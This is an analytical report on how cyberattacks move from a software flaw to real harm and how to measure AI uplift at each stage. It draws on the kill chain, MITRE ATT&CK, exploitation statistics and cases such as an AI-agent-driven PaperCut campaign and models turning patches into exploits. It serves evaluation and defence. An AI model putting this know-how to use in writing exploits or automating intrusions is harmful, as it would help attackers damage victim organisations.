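# From Exploit to Harm: The Later Stages of Cyberattacks and How to Measure AI Uplift at Each

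## The stages between a software flaw and real harm

A cyberattack is an attempt to break into, misuse or disable computer systems that belong to someone else. Security specialists divide it into a sequence of stages, called the attack lifecycle, that starts with choosing a target and ends with theft, extortion or disruption. A software flaw leads to harm only if someone finds a system that has the flaw, reaches it, gets in, stays unnoticed for long enough and then does something that makes the owner lose money, data or working time. AI developers and government institutes now test whether AI models help attackers, and the answer can differ from stage to stage. A model that writes attack code well may add little to an attack that later fails because the attacker can't move through the victim's network.

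### One intrusion, from flaw to loss

A hypothetical kitchen equipment wholesaler has forty staff and a part-time IT contractor. Employees who work from home log in through a remote-access gateway, a device that sits between the internet and the office network. The gateway's software has an error in how it checks who is logging in. This error is a *vulnerability*, a flaw in software or its setup that can let someone do what they should not be able to do. After two years, a researcher notices it and tells the manufacturer, which publishes a warning and a *patch*, a correction to the software. The contractor means to install the patch but doesn't get round to it.

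A criminal group reads the warning and gets an *exploit*, code or input that makes use of the vulnerability. It looks for gateways that still run the old software (*target discovery*) and finds several hundred, including the wholesaler's. It picks the wholesaler because a halt would badly hurt a firm that ships goods every day. The group sends the exploit to the gateway (*delivery*). The exploit works and gives the group *first access*, but the firm has not yet lost anything.

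Over the next ten days the group sets up a second way in, so that a restart or a changed password won't lock it out (*persistence*). It disguises its activity as an employee's ordinary work (*evasion*, which also covers avoiding the response once somebody has noticed the attack). From the gateway it reaches a file server (*lateral movement*), and from there it takes over a *domain administrator* account, which controls most of an organisation's Windows machines. It copies the payroll and customer records, destroys the backups and encrypts the servers. The wholesaler can't take orders for nine days and faces a ransom demand.

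Routine security measures would have changed the outcome. The patch would have blocked entry through the gateway, an alert about unusual logins might have exposed the group in its first week, and an offline backup would have spared the firm most of the nine days.

The group attacked the wholesaler through an *n-day*, a vulnerability that is already public or patched but still open on systems whose owners haven't updated them; the n stands for the number of days since disclosure. If the group had attacked before a patch existed, the flaw would have been a *zero-day*, and even the most diligent contractor could not have fixed it by updating. Each vulnerability in the public catalogue has a CVE (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures) number, made up of a year and a serial number, so that everyone can refer to the same flaw. The number doesn't show whether attackers use the flaw, but lists of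 known exploited vulnerabilities do. The best known, which the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) has kept since 2021, includes a vulnerability only if there is evidence that somebody has exploited it in practice. A vulnerability missing from the list may still have been exploited, since victims may not notice or report an attack.

### The kill chain

The most widely used division of an attack into stages comes from *Intelligence-Driven Computer Network Defense* (Hutchins, Cloppert and Amin, 2011), a paper from the American defence company Lockheed Martin. It adapts the "kill chain" from US military targeting doctrine, whose steps are find, fix, track, target, engage and assess. A failure at any step interrupts the whole chain. The paper's version for computer intrusions has seven phases. The last column of the table lists one defence for each phase, taken from the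 paper's matrix of countermeasures.

| Phase | What the attacker does | At the wholesaler | One defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reconnaissance | Researches and selects targets | Finds the outdated gateway and judges that the firm would pay | Analysis of visits to the firm's website |
| Weaponization | Joins an exploit to a remote-control program | Prepares a package for this type of gateway | Network intrusion detection |
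| Delivery | Transmits the package to the target | Sends it to the gateway | A vigilant user |
| Exploitation | Triggers the code, usually through a vulnerability | Uses the login flaw | The patch |
| Installation | Plants a lasting way in | Sets up its second entrance | Antivirus software |
| Command and control | Opens a channel for giving instructions | Directs the gateway from outside | Firewall rules |
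| Actions on objectives | Steals, alters or disrupts, or moves on to other machines | Reaches the server, copies the files, encrypts | Audit logs |

The model's developers were defending against well-funded groups that came back month after month, and they objected to starting work only after a break-in. They argued that an attacker has to get through every phase, so "just one mitigation" breaks the chain. They illustrated this with three attempts by one group over seven months. In December the defenders blocked the delivery and uncovered a zero-day exploit. In March the group sent the same exploit in new packaging by a new route, which defeated the defences at those two phases, but a mitigation elsewhere in the chain was in place. By June the defenders had defences covering the phases from weaponization through command and control.

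Hutchins and colleagues complained that security vendors focused on new zero-day exploits and missed that "the exploit is but one change in a broader process". Attackers with a new exploit gain nothing from it if they then use a control server that the defenders already block. By the same reasoning, an AI tool that supplies better exploits improves one of the seven phases of an attack, and its effect on harm depends on how the attacker fares in the other six.

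Breaking a phase ends the attempt, but the group may try the wholesaler again or move to the next firm on its list. If it moves on, the wholesaler's contractor can count that as a success. Anyone estimating harm across all firms, however, has to ask whether the loss has merely shifted to another firm.

### Attacks that skip and loop

Suppose the contractor had installed the patch, but the group bought an employee's password from another criminal and logged in. The patch would make no difference, because the attack uses no software flaw or exploit. It also has no weaponization phase. The exploitation phase could loosely include the login, since Hutchins and colleagues allowed that an attacker may exploit "the users themselves", but they developed their model around malicious programs that arrive by email attachment, website or USB stick, the three most common routes that Lockheed Martin's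 team saw between 2004 and 2010.

Later writers made this their main complaint. Sadlek, Čeleda and Tovarňák (2022), in *Identification of Attack Paths Using Kill Chain and Attack Graphs*, say the model is often criticized for focusing on malware and fitting poorly with phishing, which uses deceptive messages to get people to give up passwords or open files. *Adapting cybersecurity frameworks to manage frontier AI risks* (2024) calls the chain an "idealized description" that attackers do not always follow. The order of the phases is also a problem. Inside the wholesaler's network, the group looks around, takes a password, moves to another machine and looks around again. It repeats this perhaps five or six times, and all of this falls under the kill chain's last phase.

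One repair, Paul Pols's Unified Kill Chain, lengthens the chain to 18 phases, though according to *Multi-Stage Attack Detection via Kill Chain State Machines* (2021) an attack does not have to pass through all of them. Pols also gave movement from one machine to another its own place in the chain, and *Chasing the Shadows* (2024) credits him with showing how this movement creates choke points that an attack has to pass through. Part of the original promise therefore holds, but blocking a phase stops an attack only where the attacker has no way round it. The patch closes one of several ways in, but a group that wants to sell the payroll records has to get them out of the network.

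MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attacker behaviour maintained by the American non-profit MITRE, has no fixed order of stages. MITRE's *Frequently Asked Questions* defines a *tactic* as the attacker's reason for an action and a *technique* as the way of doing it. For example, obtaining passwords is a tactic (Credential Access), and extracting them from a compromised machine is a technique that serves it. Sub-techniques describe the method more narrowly, and procedures record how particular groups have carried it out. An intrusion need not involve every tactic, so ATT&CK can describe the one with the bought password as well as the one with the exploit.

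MITRE's catalogue of attacks on organisations' networks has 15 tactics: Reconnaissance, Resource Development, Initial Access, Execution, Persistence, Privilege Escalation, Stealth, Defense Impairment, Credential Access, Discovery, Lateral Movement, Collection, Command and Control, Exfiltration and Impact. Much of the detail concerns what happens after entry, because the catalogue began in 2013 in a research project on detecting intruders who were already inside Windows networks. Version 20, dated 13 October 2026, divides the tactics into 227 techniques and 479 sub-techniques, according to MITRE's October *Updates* (2026). The entries come mainly from public reports of incidents, so the catalogue probably omits methods that no one has written about.

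### What happened to the evasion category

Anyone comparing studies of evasion needs to know which version of ATT&CK each one used. Before version 19, the catalogue had a single tactic called Defense Evasion. CISA's *Credential Access (TA0006)* reproduces its definition, which covered both uninstalling security software and disguising malicious code. MITRE's *Updates* (2026) for April describes how version 19, released on 28 April 2026, split the tactic in two. *Stealth* means blending in with legitimate activity while, in MITRE's *Stealth* entry, "leaving defensive systems intact". MITRE defines *Defense Impairment* as direct interference with those systems, so that defenders can't see what is happening or can't trust what they see. The group that passed for an employee at the wholesaler was using Stealth, whereas switching off the antivirus software would have been Defense Impairment.

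Stealth kept the old category's identifier, TA0005, so the same code has a broader meaning in data from before April 2026 than in data from after it. The security company Elastic explains to its customers, in *Remap detection rules to MITRE ATT&CK v19*, how to find and relabel the custom detection rules that the split affects. MITRE's page for the separate ATT&CK matrix for mobile devices still listed the undivided category in June 2026.

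*Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) used version 18 to classify the activity of 832 accounts that the AI developer Anthropic had banned for malicious cyber activity. The data run from March 2025 to March 2026, the year before the change. Defense Evasion appeared in 84.4% of the accounts. That single label covered both disguising files or code, which 64.7% of the accounts had used AI to do, and getting past, disabling or tampering with security tools, which about 55% had used it to do. These need separate tests because a tool could be good at one and useless at the other.

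A list of ATT&CK techniques also doesn't show the order of events, which step led to which, or who decided to take each one. Guru and colleagues encountered this problem with an espionage campaign that Anthropic had disrupted and made public in November 2025. The campaign used 30 techniques, about as many as each of dozens of accounts they rated as medium risk, but in this case an AI agent linked the stages together while people gave strategic direction. Version 18 of ATT&CK had no entry for that. Version 20 has added techniques for AI-enabled activity, but counting techniques will still reveal little about how much of the work people did. Partly for this reason, threat models for AI often combine ATT&CK with the kill chain. The Frontier Model Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026), for example, describes the kill chain as a guide to how an attack progresses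 and ATT&CK as a map of the methods.

### Uplift and its baseline

*Uplift* is the difference between what an attacker achieves with an AI tool and what the same attacker would achieve with the best other tools. It takes three forms.

- *Capability*: the attacker does something that was out of reach. A novice who could have entered the wholesaler's gateway but got no further now takes over the domain administrator's account.
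- *Throughput*: the attacker does more of the same, or does it faster. A group that could handle three wholesalers a month handles twelve, by methods it already knew.
- *Autonomy*: the attack needs less human work. One person supervises what used to occupy four, or the tool carries on overnight with nobody watching.

The first two names come from Google DeepMind's *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI* (Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues, 2025). It lists autonomous systems separately, as a source of novel risks. *SoK* (2026), a survey of AI and the security of critical infrastructure, uses a similar grouping. It finds the evidence strongest for assisted or semi-autonomous attacks and weaker for AI systems that compromise such infrastructure entirely on their own.

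Each form of uplift needs its own measure. Capability is measured by the share of people who complete a task they would otherwise fail, throughput by the time and cost per victim, and autonomy by how often a person has to step in. A pass-or-fail test on skilled attackers can therefore show no uplift from a tool that would let them attack four times as many firms.

These figures need a baseline to be meaningful. If *Y*₁ is the result attackers get with the tool and *Y*₀ is the result they would get without it, the uplift is *Y*₁ − *Y*₀, or *Y*₁ / *Y*₀ if a ratio is more useful. For example, if 10 of 20 testers take over a simulated network with an AI tool and 9 of 20 comparable testers do so without it, the uplift is five percentage points. If only 1 of 20 succeeds without it, the same 50% success rate with the tool is an uplift of 45 points, a tenfold increase. The same tester can't do the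 exercise both with and without the tool, because they would already know the network the second time. Evaluators who want to isolate the tool's effect therefore randomly assign people to work with or without it. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) sets out to standardise this design.

An attacker without the AI tool still has search engines, public scanning software, ready-made exploits and other criminals to ask, so the baseline for measuring uplift should include these resources. One AI developer's safety framework, quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), accordingly sets its threshold for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons at "material uplift" beyond other publicly available research or tools. The assessors objected that the developer never said how much uplift is material.

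Keeping AI out of the baseline is getting harder. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for chemical and biological evaluations, describes comparison groups that have internet access but no AI. Search engines now have AI built in, and participants can use a chatbot at home. If that help improves their results, it raises *Y*₀ and makes the tool being tested look less useful than it is. Some evaluators may prefer a baseline that includes older AI models, because attackers already have those. That is sensible, but the result then measures what one new model adds and is not comparable to a figure for AI as a whole.

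Definitions vary in the same way between organisations. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* finds that the research institute RAND counts any gain in human performance from access to AI, while OpenAI has used the word "uplift" to mean a change from one model version to the next. The word also implies an improvement, though the measured effect can be zero or negative. In *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025), language models standing in for human experts estimated that, in some scenarios, current AI tools would mislead attackers and slow them down. These simulated opinions are much weaker evidence than a trial would be, but the effect is plausible. A novice who follows confident but bad advice inside the wholesaler's network may set off an alarm that a more cautious novice would have avoided, and only a comparison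 with people working without the tool would reveal this.

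## How many vulnerabilities lead to harm, and where the others stop

Most published vulnerabilities are never used in a known attack. In 2026 the number of new entries in the public catalogue rose steeply, while the number that attackers used rose much less. An attacker who uses one may still fail at a later stage. Counts of vulnerabilities, break-ins and losses can therefore differ by factors of ten or a hundred, so one count can't be reliably estimated from another.

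### Two counts of exploited vulnerabilities

Google Threat Intelligence Group, which tracks attackers, observed exploitation of about 0.23% of the vulnerabilities disclosed from January to August 2026, or one in 431. Help Net Security's *The vulnerabilities AI finds are the ones attackers want* (2026) reports the data. Monthly disclosures rose from 5,045 to 10,740 over that period. Google recorded 141 exploited vulnerabilities in those eight months, compared with 127 in all of 2025. Although the share is small, the average number exploited each month rose by two-thirds, from 10.6 to 17.6.

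Google's researchers think most of the growth comes from n-days. Their averages of about 8 zero-days a month in 2025 and 11 a month in 2026 allow a rough check. If the totals include those zero-days, subtracting them leaves about 31 n-days for 2025 and 53 for the first eight months of 2026, a rise from 2.6 a month to 6.6. The researchers suggest, but don't claim to have shown, that attackers may be using language models to study patches and announcements.

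The security company VulnCheck reports a rate six times Google's. Garrity (2026), in *State of Exploitation 1H-2026*, counted 495 vulnerabilities whose first evidence of exploitation appeared between January and June, equal to 1.4% of the number of CVEs published in those six months. Much of the difference comes from the age of the vulnerabilities, which VulnCheck's full report, *State of Exploitation 1H 2026* (2026), breaks down.

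| Time from publication to first evidence of exploitation | Vulnerabilities | Share of the 495 |
|---|---|---|
| On or before the day of publication | 116 | 23.4% |
| 1–31 days | 75 | 15.2% |
| 32–365 days | 156 | 31.5% |
| 1–2 years | 56 | 11.3% |
| 2–4 years | 37 | 7.5% |
| More than 4 years | 55 | 11.1% |

Of the 495 vulnerabilities, 148 (30%) had been public for more than a year. VulnCheck divides the number of vulnerabilities, old and new, that attackers started to use in a half-year by the number published in the same period. Because the first number includes old vulnerabilities, the ratio doesn't give the chance that a new one will be exploited. Google's 0.23% is closer to that chance because it covers only vulnerabilities disclosed in 2026.

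VulnCheck's data allow a comparable estimate. A ratio of 1.4% implies about 35,000 published CVEs, of which attackers exploited roughly 200 within 31 days. Adding the whole 32–365 day row brings the total to at most about 350, because some of the vulnerabilities in that row must date from 2025. The share of new vulnerabilities exploited within the half-year is therefore between about 0.6% and 1%, still two and a half to four times Google's figure.

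The rest of the gap probably comes from what each organisation accepts as evidence. VulnCheck collects reports from many places, and 79 sources were first to report at least one of the 495. Several of the most productive sources run sensors that record attack traffic or specialise in WordPress, the software behind many websites. A third of VulnCheck's list concerns such website software, much of it small WordPress add-ons that Google's analysts may rarely come across. VulnCheck also runs decoys, which are real vulnerable machines set out to attract attackers, and saw 61 of the 495 exploited on them. CISA's list of known exploited vulnerabilities, the strictest of the three, included only 12 of those 61.

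None of these counts measures harm. A vulnerability counts once whether attackers used it on one victim or ten thousand, and an attack on a decoy can count even though it harms nobody. VulnCheck's ratio can also fall while the number of exploited vulnerabilities rises. The ratio has fallen from 2.7% in the second half of 2023, but in the latest half-year the number of exploited vulnerabilities rose by 10% over the previous one. The ratio fell only because published CVEs rose by 45%.

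### Vulnerabilities found with AI

If AI tools find many more vulnerabilities, it matters whether attackers exploit those vulnerabilities as often as others. Garrity combined a list from the Berkeley Vulnerability Research Initiative with his own list of discoveries credited to Anthropic. Of the 1,061 vulnerabilities attributed to AI-assisted discovery, attackers had exploited 14, or 1.3%. He concludes that this closely matches the general rate and that vulnerabilities found with AI are not inherently more likely to be exploited.

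The 1.3% and 1.4% aren't directly comparable, because the 1.3% is a share of a fixed set of vulnerabilities, whereas the 1.4% includes attacks on flaws that had been public for years. The rate for AI-discovered vulnerabilities is slightly higher than the 0.6% to 1% estimated for new vulnerabilities. But it is based on only 14 cases, so allowing for chance, the true rate could be anywhere between about 0.7% and 2.2%. Some of the 1,061 may also have been public for longer than six months, which would have given attackers more time. We therefore can't tell from these data whether the rate for AI-discovered vulnerabilities differs from the rate for new vulnerabilities in general.

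Google's data give some reason to expect a higher rate. Half of the vulnerabilities that Google thinks AI discovered allow *remote code execution* (running programs on a machine from elsewhere), compared with 26% of the others. Google rated 39% of the AI-discovered vulnerabilities low risk, compared with 69% of the others. Its researchers attribute these differences largely to research teams asking AI agents to examine important infrastructure. An AI agent found one such flaw in BeyondTrust's remote-support software. One group was attacking it within four days of disclosure, and five more groups were doing so within seven.

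Anthropic's Project Glasswing had the most lopsided ratio of findings to exploited vulnerabilities. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes the project as an effort to secure critical software with that model. Anthropic reported 23,019 findings. Garrity could trace 126 of them to published CVEs and found one that attackers had exploited.

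The usable exploitation rate is 1 in 126 findings with a traceable CVE, or about 0.8%, though a single case is too little evidence for a general rate. A rate of 1 in 23,000 would be wrong because outsiders can't match an attack to a finding that has no public description, so the 22,893 findings without a traceable CVE can't be counted as vulnerabilities that attackers ignored. Glasswing is also a project for defenders, so a low exploitation rate is the intended result where it gets flaws fixed before attackers learn of them. Neither of Garrity's lists includes flaws that attackers find with AI, which would normally come to light as zero-days with no sign of how anyone found them.

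### Eighty days or one day

Estimates of how quickly attackers exploit vulnerabilities differ even more than estimates of how often they do. Garrity puts the median time from a CVE's publication to the first evidence of exploitation at 80 days in the first half of 2026, down from 120 in 2025. The Zero Day Clock, a public dashboard, puts the average time from disclosure to confirmed exploitation at one day in 2026, down from a week in 2025, and forecasts one minute for 2027 (Infosecurity Magazine, 2026).

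The Clock must cover a much younger group of vulnerabilities than VulnCheck's data, or its "average" must be something other than a mean, such as a median. In VulnCheck's data, the 55 flaws more than four years old would alone push the mean above 160 days, even if attackers had used all the others on the day of publication.

Recently published vulnerabilities make attackers look faster than they are, because the slower attacks haven't happened yet. Suppose that researchers publish ten vulnerabilities on the same day, and that attackers first use them after 0, 1, 5, 20, 60, 120, 200, 400, 700 and 1,500 days. The median is 90 days, but anyone who calculates it a month after publication sees only the first four and gets 3 days. If the Clock groups vulnerabilities by year of publication, this effect accounts for part of its fall from a week to a day, and a forecast that extends the fall to one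 minute includes the same error.

VulnCheck avoids the worst of this by grouping vulnerabilities by when their exploitation became known, which keeps older ones in the data. But its median can fall even if attackers get no faster. When researchers publish far more vulnerabilities, attackers have more new ones to choose from, so the typical age of the ones they use falls.

The number exploited within 31 days of publication is a steadier measure, since nearly every vulnerability in the group was published at least 31 days ago. Garrity found about 200 for the first half of 2026, in line with the 2024 and 2025 groups (196 and 194). The share exploited on or before the day of publication fell from 28.9% in 2025 to 23.4%. This suggests that the drop from 120 to 80 days doesn't come from an increase in attacks in the first month. Garrity calls the analysis early because evidence about recent vulnerabilities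 often arrives late.

### The PHP flaws of October 2026

All these figures also depend on which events mark the start and end of the measured period. In October 2026 the maintainers of PHP, the programming language used by about 70% of websites whose server language is known, patched two flaws nicknamed PHP2Shell. An outsider could use them to take over a web server without logging in. The maintainers had scheduled the release for 14:00 UTC on 21 October, but some details leaked earlier. According to Fastly's *PHP2Shell*, the CVE numbers were circulating on forums the afternoon before, and that evening one of the companies that had found the flaws accidentally published a video of its exploit.

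| Event | Time relative to the release |
|---|---|
| Amazon records an attempt on a decoy | 4 days before |
| Fastly sees the first scanning tool named after the flaws | 10 hours before |
| CISA lists the flaws as exploited | 5 days after |
| Palo Alto Networks verifies that an attacker took over its firewalls | 8 days after |

An analyst at the security company Symantec, quoted in Infosecurity Magazine, gave another figure of 19 minutes from publication to the first reported attempts. Each of these figures is a defensible "time to exploit", and they range from minus four days to plus eight. The last row gives the date of verification, so the firewall attacks themselves must have come earlier.

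Cloudflare, which carries traffic for many websites, saw tens of thousands of exploitation attempts in the first 45 minutes after the announcement, and later millions, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *PHP2Shell Exploitation Attempt Detected Four Days Before Disclosure*. Some of the traffic was harmless. Fastly stored about 250,000 early requests from tools named after the flaws, and the senders had labelled around a third of them as defensive checks.

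According to SC Media's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive*, there were no public reports of a successful attack as of 26 October. Palo Alto Networks withdrew a statement linking a breach at a European government agency to the flaws, and ConsumerAffairs' *PHP security update* describes a similar correction by the security company Sophos. One researcher did record 35 successful takeovers of his own decoys, but he had set them up to favour the attacker.

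A likely reason, according to a specialist quoted in TechRadar's *AWS says hackers tried to exploit PHP security issues days before fix* (2026), is that most of the public exploits, many of them written with AI, couldn't get past memory randomization on real systems. This protection places a program's code and data at random positions in memory, and a reliable attack has to get around it. Two security companies said they had built exploits that worked with the protection switched on, so it slowed attackers down but didn't make the attack impossible.

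The confirmed victims were Palo Alto Networks devices, not websites. Some of the company's firewalls use PHP in the web page where administrators manage them. An attacker with suspected links to China got in through this page, then used a second flaw, public since May, to gain full control of 24 firewalls and one management server (Infosecurity Magazine, *Palo Alto Fixes Fragnesia Kernel Bug Chained With PHP2Shell in Firewall Attacks*). The attack worked only where the management page was open to the internet, and the company found that about 0.02% of its customers' devices were both exposed in this way and affected. *PHP2Shell Attacks Root Palo Alto Firewalls but Fail Against WordPress* (Arghire, 2026) reports no known compromises of WordPress sites as of the end of October.

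Twenty-five machines out of tens of millions is very few, but the number may grow. Cybernews' *PHP exploitation in full force* (2026) cites scans that found 32.5 million PHP services still reporting a vulnerable version nearly a week after the patch, about three-quarters of those that reported a version, though some had received the fix without a change of version number. In Information Age's *Hackers exploit critical PHP flaws in the wild*, a security company's founder says that confirmed compromises usually surface weeks or months later. A firewall also protects everything behind it, so even 25 machines could mean serious losses for their owners.

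WordPress had seen a milder version of the same rush in July. Attackers were exploiting a flaw in its core software about 90 minutes after the patch, according to UT Austin RSOC's *Ninety minutes from patch to attack* (2026). But WordPress had forced automatic updates onto users' sites, so Wordfence's *WP2Shell WordPress Exploit Technical Analysis and Real Attack Data* (2026) expected that most were no longer vulnerable and warned against reading the heavy traffic as a rise in successful attacks.

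### The PaperCut campaign

In the PaperCut campaign of August and September 2026, by contrast, the exploit worked on hundreds of real servers. PaperCut makes print-management software. On 27 August it issued emergency patches for two flaws that attackers were already exploiting (SC Media, 2026). Together, the flaws let an outsider run code on the print server without logging in.

GreyNoise (2026), a company that studies attacks through a network of sensors, followed an attacker, probably a Russian speaker, who began work on 31 August. The attacker used Codex, OpenAI's software for running coding agents, with a model from the Chinese developer DeepSeek. They compared the patched and unpatched versions of PaperCut, built a small practice network and assembled lists of targets. Just under four hours after starting from an empty workspace, they got into a first real server, in Australia, and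 about two hours later they became domain administrator there. The next morning, hundreds of AI agents launched the full campaign and broke into 11 organisations in 26 seconds.

By the end of 2 September, the attacker had compromised at least 440 servers. GreyNoise linked them to 395 organisations in 48 countries. Nearly half of the servers were in education, probably because schools and universities are PaperCut's main customers. The table counts servers, and each row is assumed to be a subset of the one above.

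| Furthest stage reached | Servers | Lost since the previous row | Share of all 440 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacker runs code on the print server | 440 | – | 100% |
| Attacker takes credentials | 280 | 36.4% | 63.6% |
| Attacker takes system or domain secrets | 147 | 47.5% | 33.4% |
| Attacker becomes domain administrator | 12 | 91.8% | 2.7% |
| Theft, extortion or disruption | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |

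The largest drop-off by far comes between stealing secrets and gaining access to the domain administrator's account. When the attacker did gain that access, it took between 5 and 144 minutes, and the victim's own set-up made it possible each time. Some victims had left a powerful account's credentials on the print server. Others had not installed patches from 2021 on their central Windows servers, or ran PaperCut with far more rights than it needed. An organisation without any of these weaknesses could lose its print server and still keep control of its network, at least against this attacker.

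Even so, 12 domain takeovers is a minimum. GreyNoise says the attacker did not immediately follow up on all the compromised victims, and that the delays of several days before some takeovers came only from the attacker's inaction. A server can therefore be missing from the bottom of the table because the victim's defences stopped the attacker or because the attacker hadn't tried yet. If a quarter of the 147 servers whose secrets were stolen had eventually led to domain takeovers, the total would have been about 37. The count is also inexact, because GreyNoise's timeline puts the first takeover in Australia but its breakdown by country shows none there.

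The attacker's own files show that inattention was only part of the explanation. Investigators found them on a server that the attacker had left open to the internet, and Blackpoint Cyber's *Death by a Thousand PaperCuts* describes their contents. On 1 September the attacker's software was working through 517 targets. A summary from that day sorts 291 failures by cause:

- On 161 targets the exploit seemed to start but never returned the expected result.
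- On 60 the attacker could run code but failed to create an administrator account.
- On 56 the server rejected a change of settings that the attack needed.
- The other 14 timed out or failed in some rarer way.

So around four-fifths of these failures came before the attacker had confirmed control of the server, although the exploit had worked in the practice network. Real servers varied in ways that those in the practice network did not. Among the 60 failures after control was confirmed, Windows denied permission in 19 cases, at least 17 machines couldn't reach the expected domain, and 7 weren't running Windows.

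Many of these failures were temporary. The attacker's software could retry unfinished targets for up to 100 rounds, and between rounds the AI agents sorted the errors and corrected the code. One fix to how the software connected to servers allowed it to complete eight more targets. On 3 September, 398 candidates for further work remained. The files marked 367 as failed or incomplete, and the other 31 lacked only a later step in collecting credentials. "Incomplete" could mean that the attack had met an obstacle or that the work was unfinished, so the files don't show how many more domains the attacker could have taken over.

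Blackpoint stresses that the files contain no evidence of an AI model choosing and compromising hundreds of targets without human involvement. The methods were familiar, and the AI mainly saved effort in debugging, tracking victims and retrying. This looks like what the previous section calls uplift in throughput, but nobody can say how large it was because there is no comparable campaign run without AI.

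GreyNoise also couldn't tell whether the attacker planned to sell the access to other criminals or use it for theft or ransomware. Earlier break-ins through PaperCut have ended in extortion. GreyNoise and its partners worked to warn the victims, which may have closed off some of the access before anyone used it.

### What cheaper exploits could change

Past exploitation rates come from a time when few people could write exploits. If writing them becomes easy, attackers may start using vulnerabilities that weren't worth the effort before. *Measuring LLMs' impact on N-day exploits* (Xiao, Abbott and colleagues, 2026) provides the strongest evidence for this possibility. The team, at Anthropic, tested how well AI models turn a patch into an exploit. A patch helps attackers because it shows what the manufacturer changed and therefore where the flaw was.

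The team tested the models on 18 security patches for the part of Firefox that runs JavaScript, the code in web pages. The models received the code change, a severity rating and working copies of the software from before and after the fix, but had no internet access. They first had to produce an input that crashed only the unpatched version, then turn the crash into an exploit that read a secret from a file JavaScript should not be able to reach. Mythos Preview produced a crash for 14 of the 18 patches and a full exploit for 8. The first exploit took just under an hour, and all eight took about twelve hours. Claude Opus 4.8, a publicly available model tested with its safeguards off, produced 11 crashes and 2 exploits.

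The second test used 21 flaws in the core of Windows, for which Microsoft doesn't publish the source code. Mythos Preview crashed the system with 18 of them. It used 8 of them to go from an ordinary user's rights to full control of the machine, at an average cost of about $2,000 per exploit. No other model completed a full exploit. Microsoft had rated 14 of the 21 flaws as less likely or unlikely to be exploited, but Mythos Preview produced crashes for 13 of these and a full exploit for one.

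The comparison with defenders' speed is worrying. The Firefox fixes were visible in the public source code for a median of 19 days before users received them in a release. Microsoft's automatic patching service, which Xiao and colleagues regard as fast, typically takes seven days to offer a patch to 90% of an organisation's devices. They also cite a sample from 2020 in which 16 of 25 n-days took attackers a month or more to exploit.

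These results cover only part of an attack. The Firefox test ran on the JavaScript component alone, without the full browser's further protections. The Windows flaws are useful only to someone who can already run programs on the machine. Xiao and colleagues acknowledge that finding targets, delivering the exploit and avoiding detection also take time and resources, but they still conclude that a lone operator with "no specialized expertise" could turn a month's patches into exploits in an afternoon. Their experiment doesn't test that claim, because no novices took part and specialists had prepared the software, the tools and the automatic checks.

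The PaperCut attacker did much the same thing outside the laboratory, with a different model and within four days of the patch. Eurasia Review's *AI Is Shrinking The World’s Cyber Defense Window* describes another case, which Google made public on 16 November 2026. Google found a system of AI agents on an exposed server. The agents were set up to compare software before and after patches, prepare exploits and carry out attack steps without a person approving each one. The server also held stolen data, though Google did not show that every exploit had worked.

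Making exploits easier to develop can increase harm even if later stages still stop most attacks. In the PaperCut campaign, the attacker became domain administrator on 2.7% of the compromised servers. If a better exploit had compromised 880 servers instead of 440 and that share had stayed the same, the attacker would have become domain administrator on 24 servers instead of 12. The share might have fallen if the attacker had no time to follow up on the extra servers, which is one reason specialists disagree over which stage limits attackers. The statistics from 2026 don't yet show whether easier exploit development will lead to more harm. VulnCheck's count of early exploitation was flat up to June, while Google's data to August suggest a sharp rise in exploited n-days. Few attackers can have had access to a model like Mythos Preview in either period.

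### EternalBlue and BlueKeep

Two older cases show how much damage can vary between vulnerabilities that look equally dangerous. The US National Security Agency developed EternalBlue, an exploit for a flaw in how Windows computers share files. A group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published it in April 2017, a month after Microsoft released a patch. WannaCry, a ransomware program that used EternalBlue to spread by itself, struck 59 days after the patch, by Xiao and colleagues' count. It infected more than 200,000 computers in about 150 countries and disrupted hospitals across England. In June a second program, NotPetya, used the same exploit and caused about $10 billion in damage, according to a White House assessment.

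BlueKeep was a flaw in the Windows service that lets people operate a computer remotely. Microsoft patched it in May 2019, including for Windows XP, which it no longer supported, and warned that the flaw could lead to another attack like WannaCry. Scans found close to a million vulnerable machines on the internet. A working exploit became public in September as part of Metasploit, a free toolkit for security testing. In November attackers used BlueKeep to install programs that mine cryptocurrency and crashed many of the machines, but no attack like WannaCry followed.

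Both flaws allowed an outsider to take over a Windows machine without a password, and in both cases the patch came before the public exploit. They differed mostly in what happened next. File sharing was active on most office computers, so each infected machine could attack others on its network. NotPetya also stole passwords, which let it spread to computers that had the patch. Far fewer machines had remote access switched on, and the public BlueKeep exploit had to be adjusted to each type of target, where a wrong guess usually caused a crash. Defenders had also had months of warnings and had recently seen how expensive such an attack could be. We can't tell from two cases which of these factors mattered most.

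Luck also affected how much harm these attacks did. WannaCry, unlike NotPetya, checked for a particular web address before it did any damage. Within hours of the outbreak, a researcher in England registered that address, which stopped most copies from encrypting anything further.

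## Choosing the attack scenario and finding its limiting stage

The contrast between EternalBlue and BlueKeep suggests that the harm an exploit does depends not only on the flaw it uses, but also on who has the exploit, whom they attack and what they want. Evaluators therefore start by specifying those details in a *threat model*, a stated scenario for an attack. They then look for its *limiting stage*, the stage whose cost or failure rate most restricts the whole attack. An AI tool can raise harm a lot by helping at that stage, while help elsewhere may only bring the attacker to the same obstacle sooner.

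### Writing a threat model

"AI could help criminals hack companies" is too vague to test. A usable threat model names the attacker, the target, the route, the aim and the resources. For the wholesaler it might read: *four experienced criminals attack firms with 20 to 200 employees through unpatched remote-access gateways, in order to encrypt their servers and collect ransoms, with $20,000 and three months to spend.*

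Each part of that sentence determines part of the test's design. The group uses n-days, so the evaluator doesn't need to test whether the tool can find zero-days. The practice network should resemble that of a firm with a part-time IT contractor, not that of a bank with its own security team. The group wants as many ransoms as it can get, so the evaluator should measure firms per month rather than rely on one successful break-in. If the group instead wanted to read one firm's email for a year, the evaluator would have to test how long the group could stay hidden.

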